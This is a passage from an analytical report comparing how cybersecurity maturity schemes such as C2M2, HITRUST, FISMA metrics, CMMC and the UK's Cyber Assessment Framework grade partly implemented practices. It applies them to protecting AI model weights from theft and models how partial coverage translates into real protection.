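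Grades also help an organisation decide what to spend money on. The Department of Energy recommends a cycle in which the organisation evaluates itself, compares the results with a target it has chosen, ranks the gaps, fixes the most important ones and evaluates itself again. The action-count test helps with this because the group has to name the remaining actions to choose between "largely" and "partially", and the note-taker should write them down. That list gives the organisation the beginnings of a work plan and lets it estimate what each item would cost, which a bare "not met" would not.

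A grade doesn't show which gap matters most. The Department of Energy tells organisations to consider the effect on their objectives, the cost, the people available and the importance of what the domain supports, but in its guide it also suggests looking at levels with very few unimplemented practices. That is a good way to find improvements that take little work, but a manager who wanted a better rating could use it to fix the one practice a domain still needs to reach MIL2 while leaving a more dangerous gap open elsewhere.

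Another benefit is that honest answers carry little risk, at least outside the organisation. The tool keeps all data on the user's own machine. The Department of Energy also helps US energy companies run evaluations free of charge and, according to its *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)* web page, never collects or shares the data. Unlike a defence supplier under CMMC, a manager who answers "partially" loses no contract and signs no legal declaration.

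People may find it harder to be candid inside the organisation. The department wants the evaluation's sponsor to be a senior manager whom participants recognise as in charge of their work, and it encourages all participants to stay for the whole workshop. An engineer may therefore have to describe their own work as incomplete in front of that manager.

The benefit also comes more from privacy than from grading. A private met-or-unmet checklist would be just as safe to answer honestly. Grades add an accurate middle answer, so the engineer who has issued 180 of 200 keys doesn't have to report the job as either done or not done. If an AI developer published its grades to reassure customers or regulators, most of the protection for honest answers would disappear, because the developer could then lose business over a low grade.

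C2M2 also lets organisations decide that a practice is good enough. The Department of Energy says that organisations often aim too high because they believe they need the top level in every domain. It suggests that implementing a practice "largely" might provide the desired capability at a lower cost, including upkeep. It adds that it may be "perfectly reasonable" to implement a practice only partially, or not at all, if it provides no value to the organisation's cybersecurity programme.

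This advice makes sense for an organisation that bears the consequences of its own mistakes. A utility, for example, might reasonably decide not to track every printer. The advice is less convincing when much of the harm would fall on others, as it could after a theft of model weights. If a company's permanent target is "partially", it is also unclear who can hold it to anything better. The advice also conflicts with C2M2's own levels, because an organisation that settled for "partially" on a single MIL1 practice would keep the whole domain at MIL0, even if it had good reasons.

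### A pass mark set by consensus

The main objection to C2M2's grades is that the participants decide where "partially" ends and "largely" begins. The Department of Energy asks the facilitator to have them agree on this early, so that the grades mean the same thing throughout the evaluation. It defines consensus as all participants feeling heard by the group and able to support the proposed answer. Participants do not have to agree with it. A quiet engineer who thinks a practice is only half done might go along with "largely" because the rest of the group prefers it.

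That boundary is also the pass mark for every level. In the PROGRAM example, moving a practice from "partially" to "largely" might change the domain's level, but moving one from "largely" to "fully" could not. So the distinction that most affects the result is the one the department defines least precisely. A group that wanted a higher level could describe three remaining tasks as one, such as "finish the rollout".

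An organisation also does not need documents to support its C2M2 answers, according to Industrial Cyber's *C2M2-CMMC Supplemental Guidance published for users pursuing CMMC certification*. The Software Engineering Institute's *C2M2-CMMC Supplemental Guidance* (2022), a draft for companies that use both schemes, contrasts this with CMMC Level 2, which requires evidence for 320 objectives. The institute warns that companies cannot use C2M2 results in place of a CMMC assessment, including a self-assessment.

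Defenders of C2M2 can fairly reply that CMMC assessors also use judgement, for example about how often a company must read its logs. But CMMC assessors must point to evidence, and for many contracts they come from an outside firm. In a C2M2 workshop, the people judging the work are often the people who did it.

The notes are a better defence, because if the note-taker records the remaining actions and the reason for each grade, someone can later check whether "one action" was really one. However, the tool recommends notes but does not require them. The department also advises organisations to split an evaluation in two if different parts of the business would give different answers, since a compromise could make the grade less accurate. Splitting helps when the two parts manage security differently, but not when two people disagree about the same facts.

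The objection matters less when a company tracks its own progress than when companies are compared. A company tracking itself mainly needs to grade the same way each year. It could do so by writing down rules before the first workshop, for example that two or more actions always mean "partially" unless all of them are minor, and that each action must be something one team can finish within a month. Comparing companies is harder because two groups could give the same practice different grades. This weakens C2M2 as a benchmark, one of the uses the Department of Energy intends for it.

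The objection is most serious when an outsider relies on the level. If an AI developer graded its own protection of model weights this way and announced that it had reached the top level, a customer or regulator could not tell whether its practices were fully implemented or whether its assessors had agreed to call them "largely implemented".

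## The case for grading how well a practice is managed

A C2M2 group grades a practice as it stands on the day of the workshop. Suppose all 180 people with hardware keys at the AI company got them from one engineer, who keeps the spares in a drawer. The group could fairly grade the practice "largely implemented". If the engineer resigned a month later, new staff might start logging in without keys because nobody else knew that someone had to issue them.

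A management grade tests for this weakness by rating how well an organisation documents, resources, measures and maintains a practice. The Department of Energy argues in C2M2 that the more deeply an organisation ingrains a practice, the more likely it is to keep the practice going over time and under stress, with consistent results. An "ad hoc" practice depends instead on the initiative and experience of particular people. The department accepts that talented staff can do ad hoc work very well, but says their organisation typically doesn't record what they learn, so others find it hard to repeat the work.

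The argument is plausible, but the department offers no data for it. The schemes that grade management also differ in whether they let good management make up for a missing safeguard.

### Management activities in C2M2

Each C2M2 domain has "management activities", which are similar across domains. The table shows those for the domain that covers inventories and changes to equipment.

| Level | What the organisation must do |
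|---|---|
| MIL1 | Nothing |
| MIL2 | Establish, follow and maintain documented procedures; provide enough people, money and tools |
| MIL3 | Keep up-to-date policies that set requirements; assign responsibility and authority; make sure staff have the necessary skills; evaluate and track how effective the work is |

These activities count towards a level like any other practice, so a domain with excellent technical safeguards stays at MIL1 if it has no written procedures. A domain missing even one MIL1 safeguard stays at MIL0, however good its procedures are.

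However, each activity covers a whole domain, so C2M2 does not show how well an organisation manages any single practice. A company with written procedures for nearly all of its access management could grade that activity "largely implemented" while its hardware keys still depended on the engineer's drawer.

### What NIST's Tiers describe

The four Tiers in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework have a broader scope than a C2M2 domain. NIST illustrates each Tier with one description of how an organisation governs security risk and another of how it manages that risk day to day. The table condenses both descriptions.

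| Tier | Governance | Day-to-day management | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Partial | Leaders apply the risk strategy ad hoc and set priorities without a formal basis | Staff have limited awareness of risks and deal with them case by case | The organisation is generally unaware of the risks |
| 2: Risk Informed | Managers approve practices, which may not be policy everywhere; risks and business needs shape priorities | Staff know about the risks but have no common approach, and seldom repeat risk assessments | It knows the risks but does not respond consistently or formally |
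| 3: Repeatable | Formal policies exist, work as intended and receive regular updates | The whole organisation uses consistent methods, and staff have the skills for their roles | It acts formally, for example through written agreements, and monitors the results |
| 4: Adaptive | Executives monitor security risk alongside financial risk and budget for predicted threats | The organisation adapts, using lessons learned and signs of what may come next | It uses real-time or near real-time information |

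According to NIST's October 2024 guide, leaders generally choose the Tier their organisation should meet. NIST recommends choosing Tiers overall or by Function or Category, not by Subcategory.

The descriptions concern budgets, executives, suppliers and the sharing of information across an organisation. Few of them could apply to a single practice, which suggests why Subcategories are too narrow. The AI company can manage access in a repeatable way, for example, but its hardware keys can't have an organisation-wide approach to supplier risk. A hardware key requirement is narrower than most Subcategories, so NIST's advice applies to it even more strongly.

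An assessor who still wanted to use Tiers for single practices would have to rewrite the descriptions. The guide lets organisations customise NIST's wording or write their own, but "Tier 3" would then mean whatever that assessor had decided, and an outsider could not compare it with another company's Tier 3. NIST also encourages a higher Tier only where risks or mandates call for one, or where the benefits justify the cost, so a low Tier may be a deliberate choice.

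### Scoring one practice five times

HITRUST, which runs a private security certification scheme, does grade the management of individual requirements. In its most demanding assessment, the two-year "r2", an outside assessor scores each requirement on five "maturity levels". The assessor scores every level separately, rather than placing the requirement at one of them, and the total is a weighted sum of the five scores. The weights below come from the advisory firm Wipfli's *HITRUST scoring 101*, and Vanta's *HITRUST control maturity scoring rubric* gives the same figures.

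| Maturity level | What the assessor looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A written rule that makes the practice mandatory | 15% |
| Procedure | Written steps that a qualified person could follow | 20% |
| Implemented | The practice in operation across the systems in scope | 40% |
| Measured | Regular checks on whether the practice works | 10% |
| Managed | A process for dealing with the problems those checks find | 15% |

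At each level, the assessor rates how much of the requirement the company has covered and how rigorously. The five possible ratings are worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the available points. Under the rubric in HITRUST (2023), the top rating starts at 90 percent. If the assessor counted people as the scope, the AI company would earn full marks for implementation, because its 180 key users are 90 percent of the 200 people.

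An unwritten policy or procedure can earn at most 25 percent of its points, even if staff understand it and consistently follow it. The table applies these rules to four versions of the hardware key requirement.

| Situation | Policy | Procedure | Implemented | Measured | Managed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents, but nobody uses a key | 15 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Everyone uses a key and knows the rules, but nothing is in writing | 3.75 | 5 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 48.75 |
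| Full documents, and everyone uses a key | 15 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| The same, with full marks for measurement and management | 15 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 15 | 100 |

A practice that exists only on paper earns 35 points out of 100. It should earn nothing for measurement, because HITRUST describes a measure as a way to evaluate an implemented control or requirement. Even if a lenient assessor gave full marks for measuring and managing keys that nobody used, the total would be 60.

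The pass mark of 62 applies to the average of all the requirements in a domain. If a company had documented and implemented seven of a domain's ten requirements (75 points each) but only documented the other three (35 each), the average would be 63. On the arithmetic alone, the domain would pass with three of its ten safeguards missing. HITRUST says certification allows for "a small amount of control gaps", and it typically records an unmet requirement as a gap or requires a corrective action plan. After one year, it checks progress on the required plans.

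HITRUST used to give paperwork more credit. Policy, procedure and implementation each counted for 25 percent before the current weights took effect, on 31 December 2019 according to BDO's *HITRUST CSF Assurance Program Updates*. With those older weights and today's ratings, the company with documents and no keys would score 50 and the company with keys and no documents 37.5, the reverse of their order under the current weights.

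According to HITRUST's *PRISMA Maturity Levels*, its two lighter assessments score only implementation, and measurement and management are optional even in the r2 assessment. HITRUST therefore treats management as extra assurance on top of a working safeguard. It also offers an AI security certification, but only for deployed systems, so an AI developer could not use it to certify model development.

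### Five levels for federal agencies

Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs attached to US federal agencies, grade how well the agencies manage information security every year. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires these evaluations. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the inspectors general's council (CIGIE) develop the questions, or "metrics". In their *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), a core set applies every year and others rotate. Evaluators rate each metric on five levels.

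| Level | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1: Ad Hoc | The agency has no formal policies and works reactively |
| 2: Defined | It has formal policies but does not follow them consistently |
| 3: Consistently Implemented | It follows them consistently but lacks measures of how well they work |
| 4: Managed and Measurable | It collects such measures and uses them |
| 5: Optimized | It has made the practices routine and keeps improving them |

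According to CISA's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Metrics Evaluation Guide* (2025), the lower levels test whether agencies develop sound policies and procedures, and the upper levels test how far agencies institutionalise them. The lower levels therefore favour written policy over practice. An agency that wrote a policy but did little to carry it out could reach Level 2, while one whose staff did the work well without a policy would be at Level 1. Neither would count as "effective", which requires Level 4 overall.

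Fiscal year 2025 results show how demanding that pass mark is. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) failed for the sixth year in a row, according to its office of inspector general (OIG) in *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services Compliance*. It was rated "Consistently Implemented" on the core metrics and "Ad Hoc" on the supplemental ones. HUD OIG placed the Department of Housing and Urban Development at Level 3, with scores of 3.13 on 20 core metrics and 2.67 on five supplemental ones. OPM OIG (2025) placed the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, at Level 2.

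The Small Business Administration had policies but did not implement them consistently, according to SBA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)*. FedScoop reported that the agency was at Level 5 for incident response but Level 2 in six other domains, including identity and access management. A single overall level would not show that difference.

The Environmental Protection Agency was one of the agencies that passed. EPA OIG (2026) rated it at Level 4 overall because 19 of the 25 metrics reached that level, but also found deficiencies in supply chain controls, role-specific training and data loss prevention. Data loss prevention means stopping sensitive files from leaving the network, which is also the main concern with model weights. An AI developer could likewise measure and manage most of its security well and still have a gap there.

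"Not effective" is just as easy to misread. An agency at Level 3 throughout would fail even if it consistently followed its policies, because it did not measure how well they worked. That may be a serious weakness, but it is different from having no safeguards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 18 of 23 major agencies as "not effective" in 2021 and 15 in 2022, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*. Those totals combine agencies that lacked safeguards with any that lacked only measurements. Agencies and inspectors general also told the office that some of the metrics were not useful.

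The fiscal year 2026 evaluations again use 20 core and five supplemental metrics, taken from the 2025 document, according to Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026).

### Why the Pentagon dropped its maturity processes

The Department of Defense (DoD) tried to combine management grades with strict certification but later dropped the idea. The first version of CMMC had five levels. Its requirements were divided into "practices", which were technical safeguards, and "processes", which concerned how well a company had institutionalised those safeguards. According to DoD's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), Level 1 required no processes, Level 2 required two, Level 3 three, Level 4 four and Level 5 five. A company had to meet both kinds of requirement to be certified at a level, so good processes could not offset a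 missing safeguard.

The Department of Defense (DoD) began an internal review of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in March 2021, after hundreds of public comments. Companies generally criticised the scheme as inflexible and objected to requirements that did not come from NIST, according to JD Supra's *CMMC 2.0*. In November, DoD's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) 2.0 Updates and Way Forward* (2021) announced the removal of "all maturity processes from all levels", along with the practices that DoD had added to NIST's.

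The notice gives only a general reason for the changes, to "streamline and improve implementation" of the programme. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2023) later listed the review's goals, which included enforcing security standards and ensuring accountability "while minimizing barriers to compliance".

These reasons concern cost and simplicity. DoD did not say that the processes had failed to make safeguards last, and it could hardly have known, because it suspended the scheme while it was still in a pilot phase. The episode is good evidence that management requirements are hard to impose on thousands of suppliers, including small ones, but it does not show whether the requirements work. A handful of large AI developers could bear the cost much more easily.

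The current CMMC rule keeps some management requirements. A company can still fail a requirement because a policy lacks a signature, and a company official must affirm each year that the company will maintain its safeguards. But assessors no longer judge separately how well a company has institutionalised its security practices.

### Paperwork and decay

The usual complaint about management grades is that they reward paperwork. A consultant can write a policy and a procedure in a few days, but these documents do nothing to stop an attacker who has stolen the password of someone without a security key. HITRUST rewards paperwork when it gives 35 points to a safeguard that is documented but unused, as does the federal scale when it ranks a written policy above unwritten good work. Pass marks limit this problem, but where a scheme averages its scores, as HITRUST does, documents for some safeguards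 can help make up for the absence of others.

Defenders of grading reply that undocumented safeguards decay. This is truer of some safeguards than others. If the AI company's login system rejects anyone without a key, it will keep doing so after the engineer who set it up leaves. New staff who are locked out will complain, and someone will have to find where the keys are kept. If keys are optional, new staff will log in without them and nobody may notice. Practices that people must remember to perform, such as reading logs or searching for stray copies of the weights, are even more likely to lapse.

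HITRUST lets assessors test an automated control by checking its settings and a single example, but requires them to check at least 25 days for a control that staff perform by hand every day. A management grade is likewise more informative about manual practices than about those that software enforces.

Documents alone do not prevent decay either. The imaginary contractor in the CMMC example had a signed policy on remote access, but nobody had read the logs for months. Measurement would have caught the lapse. Under HITRUST, measurement earns full marks only if the company tracks a figure over time against a stated target, and someone independent of the people running the practice prepares and reviews that figure. A monthly count of staff without keys, with a target of zero, would qualify if an auditor produced it, but would earn less if the engineer with the drawer kept the count. Yet measurement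 has the smallest weight of HITRUST's five levels, half that of a written procedure.

An assessor can also check directly whether a practice lasts. HITRUST requires a control to have operated for 90 days before testing, and samples of recurring work must come from at least 90 consecutive days of records. A company that can show a year of punctual security updates has shown that the practice lasts, whatever is in its handbook. But such records cannot show what would happen if the person responsible left, and a management grade adds information about this that an implementation grade lacks.

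That information matters more for model weights than for most assets, because a lapse of a few weeks may be long enough for a thief to copy them, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. This is a good reason to record a management grade next to the implementation grade. Adding the two together, as HITRUST does, is harder to justify, because a well-written procedure could then offset a missing safeguard.

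## The case for defined partial grades with a required minimum

CMMC assessors cannot give a partial grade. Groups using C2M2 can, but they decide for themselves what earns it. A scheme's designers can instead define in advance what an organisation must do to earn a partial grade, and specify for each practice whether that grade is enough.

The UK government assesses its own computer systems in this way, using the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, wrote the CAF for organisations that run essential services. The NCSC released the current version, *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, on 6 August 2025, according to NCC Group's *Introducing the Cyber Assessment Framework 4*. It has four objectives, divided into 14 principles and then 41 "contributing outcomes". Each outcome is a result the organisation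 should achieve, such as closely managing privileged users, and assessors grade each one separately.

### How an outcome gets its grade

For each outcome, the NCSC lists statements called indicators of good practice and sorts them into columns, one for each grade.

| Grade | When an assessor should normally give it |
|---|---|
| Achieved (green) | Every statement in the green column is true |
| Partially achieved (amber) | Every statement in the amber column is true, and the organisation gains specific, worthwhile security benefits |
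| Not achieved (red) | Any one statement in the red column is true |

The National Cyber Security Centre adds that an amber grade should mean more than "giving credit for doing something vaguely relevant".

Some outcomes have no amber column. One is "board direction", which concerns whether the board leads on security. An organisation has not achieved this outcome if its senior managers consider themselves exempt from some security policies, even if its board often discusses security.

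Privileged access does have an amber column. Privileged users, such as system administrators, can change settings, create accounts and do other things that ordinary users cannot. At an AI company, a thief who took over a privileged account might be able to open the storage that holds the weights or switch off its alarms. The table paraphrases the three columns and groups the statements by subject. A dash means the column has no statement on that subject.

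| Subject | Red: any one is true | Amber: all are true | Green: all are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access | The organisation does not know or manage who has it, or has not reviewed the list recently (for example, in the last 12 months) | It knows and manages everyone who has it, including outside firms | It reviews access rights regularly and always updates them when people join, change jobs or leave |
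| Login | Weak, such as a simple password alone | Strong, such as a second factor, for all privileged access | – |
| Accounts | People use shared, generic or default accounts, or do not separate privileged work from tasks such as email | – | Privileged users have separate accounts for that work, which the organisation closely monitors and manages |
| Extent of rights | Rights cover a whole system, not a particular role | Users have only the specific rights their role needs | The organisation can issue temporary rights that expire |
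| Activity | – | The organisation routinely reviews what privileged users do (for example, at least once a year) | It routinely reviews all such activity and records it for offline investigation |
| Terminals that are always on | Nothing extra, such as a locked room, restricts their use | – | – |

In the AI company example, 180 of the 200 people with access to the weights log in with a hardware key. Suppose all 200 count as privileged users. If the other 20 use only a password, the red statement about weak logins is true and the company has not achieved the outcome. The ISO/IEC percentages and HITRUST's rubric would both give this 90% coverage their highest rating. If the other 20 use a password and a code from an app, the company satisfies the amber statement on logins, because a code is also a second factor.

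The amber column therefore gives credit for a weaker safeguard that covers everyone, but not for a stronger one that leaves some people out. This is sensible when an attacker can pick the weakest account, although amber still falls short of RAND's SL2, which requires hardware keys.

The CAF treats stored data in a similar way. To earn either amber or green, an organisation must keep only necessary copies of important data, and one with limited knowledge of where its data is stored is graded red. An AI company that had lost track of copies of its weights could not earn even a partial grade. Amber and green differ on encryption. An organisation that encrypts its data needs justified confidence that the encryption is robust to earn green, but can earn amber with "limited or no confidence".

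### Who decides whether amber is enough

Whether an amber grade is a pass depends on the target for that outcome. The NCSC leaves the target to the body that oversees each sector, which writes a "profile" stating the required grade for each outcome. The profile can also mark outcomes as not applicable.

The Government Security Group's *Identify your in-scope systems and assign Government Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) profiles*, updated in February 2026, describes two profiles for the UK government's own systems. The Baseline profile assumes untargeted attacks by an unskilled attacker and suits most critical systems. The Enhanced profile assumes a moderately skilled or expert attacker, and departments must use it for critical national infrastructure. To choose the required grades, officials modelled the most likely damaging attacks on government and worked out which indicators would mitigate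 them, according to UK Government Security's *Introduction to the CAF*.

The table shows some of the required grades from UK Government Security's *GovAssure Government CAF Profiles* (2024).

| Outcome | Baseline | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Asset management (knowing what equipment and systems exist) | Achieved | Achieved |
| Response plan for incidents | Achieved | Achieved |
| Privileged user management | Partially achieved | Achieved |
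| Stored data | Partially achieved | Partially achieved |
| Proactive attack discovery | Not achieved | Not achieved |

Where a profile lists "not achieved" as the required grade, it sets no minimum for that outcome. The profiles date from an earlier version of the CAF, which had 39 outcomes. Baseline requires "achieved" for 10 of them, "partially achieved" for 27 and nothing for two. Enhanced requires "achieved" for 24, "partially achieved" for 13 and nothing for the same two.

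A system must reach the required grade on every outcome, so a high grade on one cannot make up for a low grade on another. UK Government Security's *GovAssure Independent Assurance Review Report (IARR)* (2026), a specimen report on a fictional "Ministry of Ministries", shows how this works. The ministry meets all four outcomes for identity and access control under Baseline, although the reviewer graded one of them amber. It meets only three of the four for system security, so it fails that whole principle.

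The specimen lists the ministry's own grade, the reviewer's grade and the verdict of "met" or "not met" side by side, so a reader can see both whether the system passed and with what grade. An outcome can pass and still need work. For example, the ministry's risk management process is graded amber and "met", but comes with three recommendations.

### Results from the UK government's own systems

The government has used the CAF since April 2023 in a programme called GovAssure. Departments grade their own critical systems, and then an independent reviewer checks the grades and evidence. In the first year, which ended in July 2024, 35 organisations assessed 72 systems and reviewers checked 58 of them, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported significant gaps, with low maturity in several basic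 areas, including asset management, monitoring and response planning. The Government Security Group, which ran the programme, told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

Both profiles require "achieved" for the asset management and response planning outcomes, so lenient targets do not explain the gaps in those areas. Monitoring is different, since Baseline accepts amber for all five monitoring outcomes.

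The National Audit Office found that departments largely overestimated their own resilience, particularly those with weaker security. The framework's written definitions of each grade evidently did not make self-assessments accurate, but they did give reviewers something specific to check them against. According to UK Government Security, an organisation with any system on the Enhanced profile now needs an independent review, but some others may use a peer review instead.

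The government knew much less before GovAssure. From 2018, departments rated themselves each year against minimum standards, and nobody outside checked the answers. The Government Security Group used these ratings to estimate that 25 percent of government organisations met the standards in 2022. The National Audit Office considered GovAssure more effective. But the government introduced independent reviews at the same time as the CAF's grades, and the reviews alone might account for much of the improvement.

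GovAssure also covers only part of the government's technology. Departments choose which critical systems to assess, and the Government Security Group believed that the 72 were a small proportion of the total. The group left out "legacy" systems, which are outdated but still in use, because many of the recommended controls would not apply to them. Departments had at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and for 63 of them both the likelihood and the impact of something going wrong were high. GovAssure therefore could not show how well departments protected some of their most vulnerable systems.

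Finding gaps has not been enough to close them. By August 2024 the Government Security Group had agreed improvement plans with departments, but by November it had not asked for progress updates. Departments also could not say whether they could pay for the plans until the government completed its 2025 spending review. In January 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) called the cyber risk to the public sector "critically high" and dropped the 2030 deadline for making all government organisations resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods. The department credited GovAssure with the first objective picture of resilience across government systems. It blamed the problems partly on old technology, a shortage of skills and outdated funding, which better grades would not fix.

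### A ladder of fixed requirements in Australia

Australia's Essential Eight covers eight kinds of protection, such as installing software updates and controlling which programs can run. It has several maturity levels, each with its own fixed requirements. An organisation that falls short of one level can still hold a lower one if it meets all of that level's requirements. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide*, the aim is equivalent protection across all eight against attackers of a given skill and persistence.

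RAND's login rules follow the same pattern. A company that uses text-message codes everywhere fully meets the SL1 rule but fails the SL2 rule. An assessor can record this without a partial grade because RAND defines the weaker safeguard as a separate requirement.

A ladder handles incomplete coverage less well. If a company blocks unapproved programs on 19 of its 20 servers, someone still has to decide whether the requirement is met, and a lower level doesn't help if it also requires blocking on every server. The assessor also has to find the server that was missed. The Australian Signals Directorate helps with this by ranking evidence in four levels of quality. The best is a test that simulates the activity the control should stop, such as trying to run a program that the system should block, which shows whether the control works. WA SOC's *Essential Eight Assessment Process Guide 2022*,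 a Western Australian government copy of the Directorate's guide, ranks inspecting the system's settings second, which shows only whether the control should work.

The CAF and the Essential Eight both define intermediate states in advance. The main difference is that a CAF profile can require different grades for different outcomes. For example, a sector can ask for green on incident response and amber on staff training without writing a new set of requirements for each combination.

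### What written grades add

Defined partial grades are attractive mainly because they have the same published meaning for every organisation. In C2M2, a group that wants a better grade can describe three remaining tasks as one. Under the CAF, a company that cannot issue temporary access rights does not satisfy a specific green statement, however many tasks the fix needs. A customer who doubted a green grade could ask for evidence on each statement.

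The duty to improve also stays clear. According to UK Government Security's *Cyber standard*, organisations "shall" meet or exceed the outcomes in the assigned profile for their critical systems. If a system is on the Enhanced profile and privileged access is amber, the department has not met the requirement, and it is clear what remains. C2M2, by contrast, lets an organisation decide that "partially implemented" is good enough. In GovAssure, the department's security chief signs off the choice of profile and an official outside the department reviews it, so the people doing the work cannot lower the target by themselves.

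Required minimums also let an organisation stop where more work would bring little benefit. NHS England's *DSPT Changes*, which explains how the English health service uses the CAF, says the NCSC did not design its framework expecting organisations to reach "achieved" on every outcome. Some outcomes describe capabilities that normally only organisations with very mature security and large resources have. A small clinic can meet its profile without them, and the profile records this as a deliberate decision.

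A scheme for model weights could write its own middle grades. RAND's SL3 rule that two people must approve every change to sensitive code might have these three columns:

| Red: any one is true | Amber: all are true | Green: all are true |
|---|---|---|
| One person can change sensitive code alone without setting off an alert | Software requires two approvals for every ordinary change; an emergency override exists, but it alerts the security team every time, and someone else reviews each use within a day | Software requires two approvals for every change, and nobody can override it |

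A company that kept an unmonitored "force submit" button would be rated red. The profile for SL3 would have to require green, because RAND allows no way to bypass the rule. A profile for a lower level could accept amber. Both the company and its assessor would know the required rating before the assessment began.

### What written grades cost

Somebody has to write each middle grade and keep it up to date. The NCSC added an amber column for wiping and disposing of equipment only in version 3.1, according to Say's *NCSC updates Cyber Assessment Framework*. Until then, an organisation that wiped most kinds of equipment properly could not receive a partial grade for it. Each new version also requires overseers to revise their profiles. Officials planned to move English councils to version 4.0 only from September 2026, partly to allow time to set a new profile, according to Local Digital's *Answers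 to your questions about the CAF for local government*. The specimen GovAssure report, updated in January 2026, still used version 3.2. Methods of attacking AI companies may change faster than overseers can update grades and profiles.

Written columns leave room for disagreement too. Suppose an AI company satisfies every amber statement on privileged access except that nobody reviews what its administrators do. No red statement covers reviewing activity, so the company fits neither column. An assessor would probably choose red because amber requires every statement to be true, but the table has no explicit rule for choosing red in this case. For putting policies into practice, the columns overlap instead. Amber includes organisations that follow "most" of their policies, while red includes those that "only partially" follow them, so one organisation could fit both.

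The NCSC accepts some of this because it wants assessors to use expert judgement and not treat the indicators as a checklist. According to UK Government Security, organisations may also use alternative safeguards if they explain them to the reviewer. This flexibility helps a company with an unusual but secure design, but it weakens the claim that a grade means the same thing everywhere, since two reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same alternative.

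The headline grade can still hide near misses, as it can under CMMC. A company that satisfies three of the four amber statements on privileged access may get the same red grade as one that satisfies none, although GovAssure gives departments the reviewer's comments on individual indicators.

People may also quote a grade or verdict without its profile. An amber grade for privileged access is "met" under Baseline but "not met" under Enhanced, so a supplier could truthfully tell a customer that a reviewer had found the requirement met, even if the customer's system needed the stricter grade. The same can happen between sectors. A health service profile from NHS England requires only "partially achieved" for an organisation's incident response plan, while both central government profiles require "achieved". A published result should therefore include the grade, the profile and the version of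 the framework.

A clear minimum can also be too low for the asset. Even the Enhanced profile requires only amber for stored data. If the government kept that minimum for version 4.0, an AI company could have little or no confidence in the encryption protecting its weights and still meet the requirement. The Government Security Group warns departments not to assume that a system meeting the Enhanced profile is impenetrable to an advanced state adversary, the kind of attacker RAND had in mind for SL4 and SL5. A developer aiming for those levels would need a profile with stricter minimums, starting with green for stored data.

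## Whether a partial grade tracks real protection

A partial grade is fair if it roughly matches the share of full protection that the incomplete practice provides. At the AI company where 180 of 200 people log in with hardware keys, coverage is 90 percent, but whether the keys stop 90 percent of thieves depends mostly on how many accounts a thief can try.

### When one gap is enough

Suppose a practice gives keys to a share c of the accounts, and a thief tries n accounts at random. A try fails if the account has a key and succeeds otherwise, so each try fails with probability c. All n tries fail with probability c^n, so the thief gets in with probability 1 − c^n.

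| Coverage | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 97% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Coverage of 90 percent gives 90 percent of the protection against a thief who tries one account, but only 35 percent against a thief who tries ten. In the second case, the first 180 keys provide about a third of the benefit and the last 20 provide the rest.

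The model leaves out several things, including the thief's knowledge and the company's alarms. Thieves rarely choose accounts at random, and one who knows which accounts lack keys needs only a single try, whatever the coverage. Alarms lower the risk by limiting the number of tries. If the company locks out a thief who chooses at random after three tries, the chance of a break-in at 90 percent coverage is 27 percent.

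The keys may also fail occasionally. If a thief could get past one key in 100, the chance of getting in at least once in 100 tries would be 63 percent at full coverage and 98 percent at 97 percent coverage. Finishing the rollout would then reduce the risk but not remove it.

The same reasoning applies to practices that lapse. If a team misses its update deadline in two months out of twelve, a thief who checks once, in a random month, has a one-in-six chance of finding a lapse, but one who checks every month that year is certain to find one.

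### When half a practice is worth having

Some practices give more protection the further an organisation takes them. For example, an AI company can limit how fast data leaves its network. Copying one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and 22 hours at 0.1 gigabits per second. The extra time is useful if somebody might notice the transfer and stop it. The table assumes that the security team takes 12 hours on average to notice a transfer and is equally likely to notice it in any hour.

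| Limit (gigabits per second) | Time to copy one terabyte | Chance of stopping the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 hours | 17% |
| 0.5 | 4.4 hours | 31% |
| 0.25 | 8.9 hours | 52% |
| 0.1 | 22 hours | 84% |

Each reduction helps, and no single step provides most of the benefit. A percentage grade could still mislead. A company that had made 90 percent of the planned cut from 1 to 0.1 gigabits per second would have a limit of 0.19, and copying the weights would take just under 12 hours. The company would have added less than half of the planned extra delay. It would do better to report the limit itself.

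The limit also has to cover every way out of the network. If the company forgets a second internet connection, a thief can use it at full speed, and a single gap again defeats the protection.

Monitoring can protect more than its coverage suggests. Suppose detection software runs on half of a company's computers and an intruder has to pass through four computers to reach the weights. If the intruder can't tell which computers have the software, the chance of passing through at least one that does is 1 − 0.5^4, or 94 percent. Partial coverage is less effective for keys, because a thief needs to find only one account without a key.

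These differences suggest a different kind of record for each type of practice.

| Practice | Effect of leaving it unfinished | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys, encryption of every copy, two-person approval | One gap may let the attacker in | Met or unmet, with a list of the gaps |
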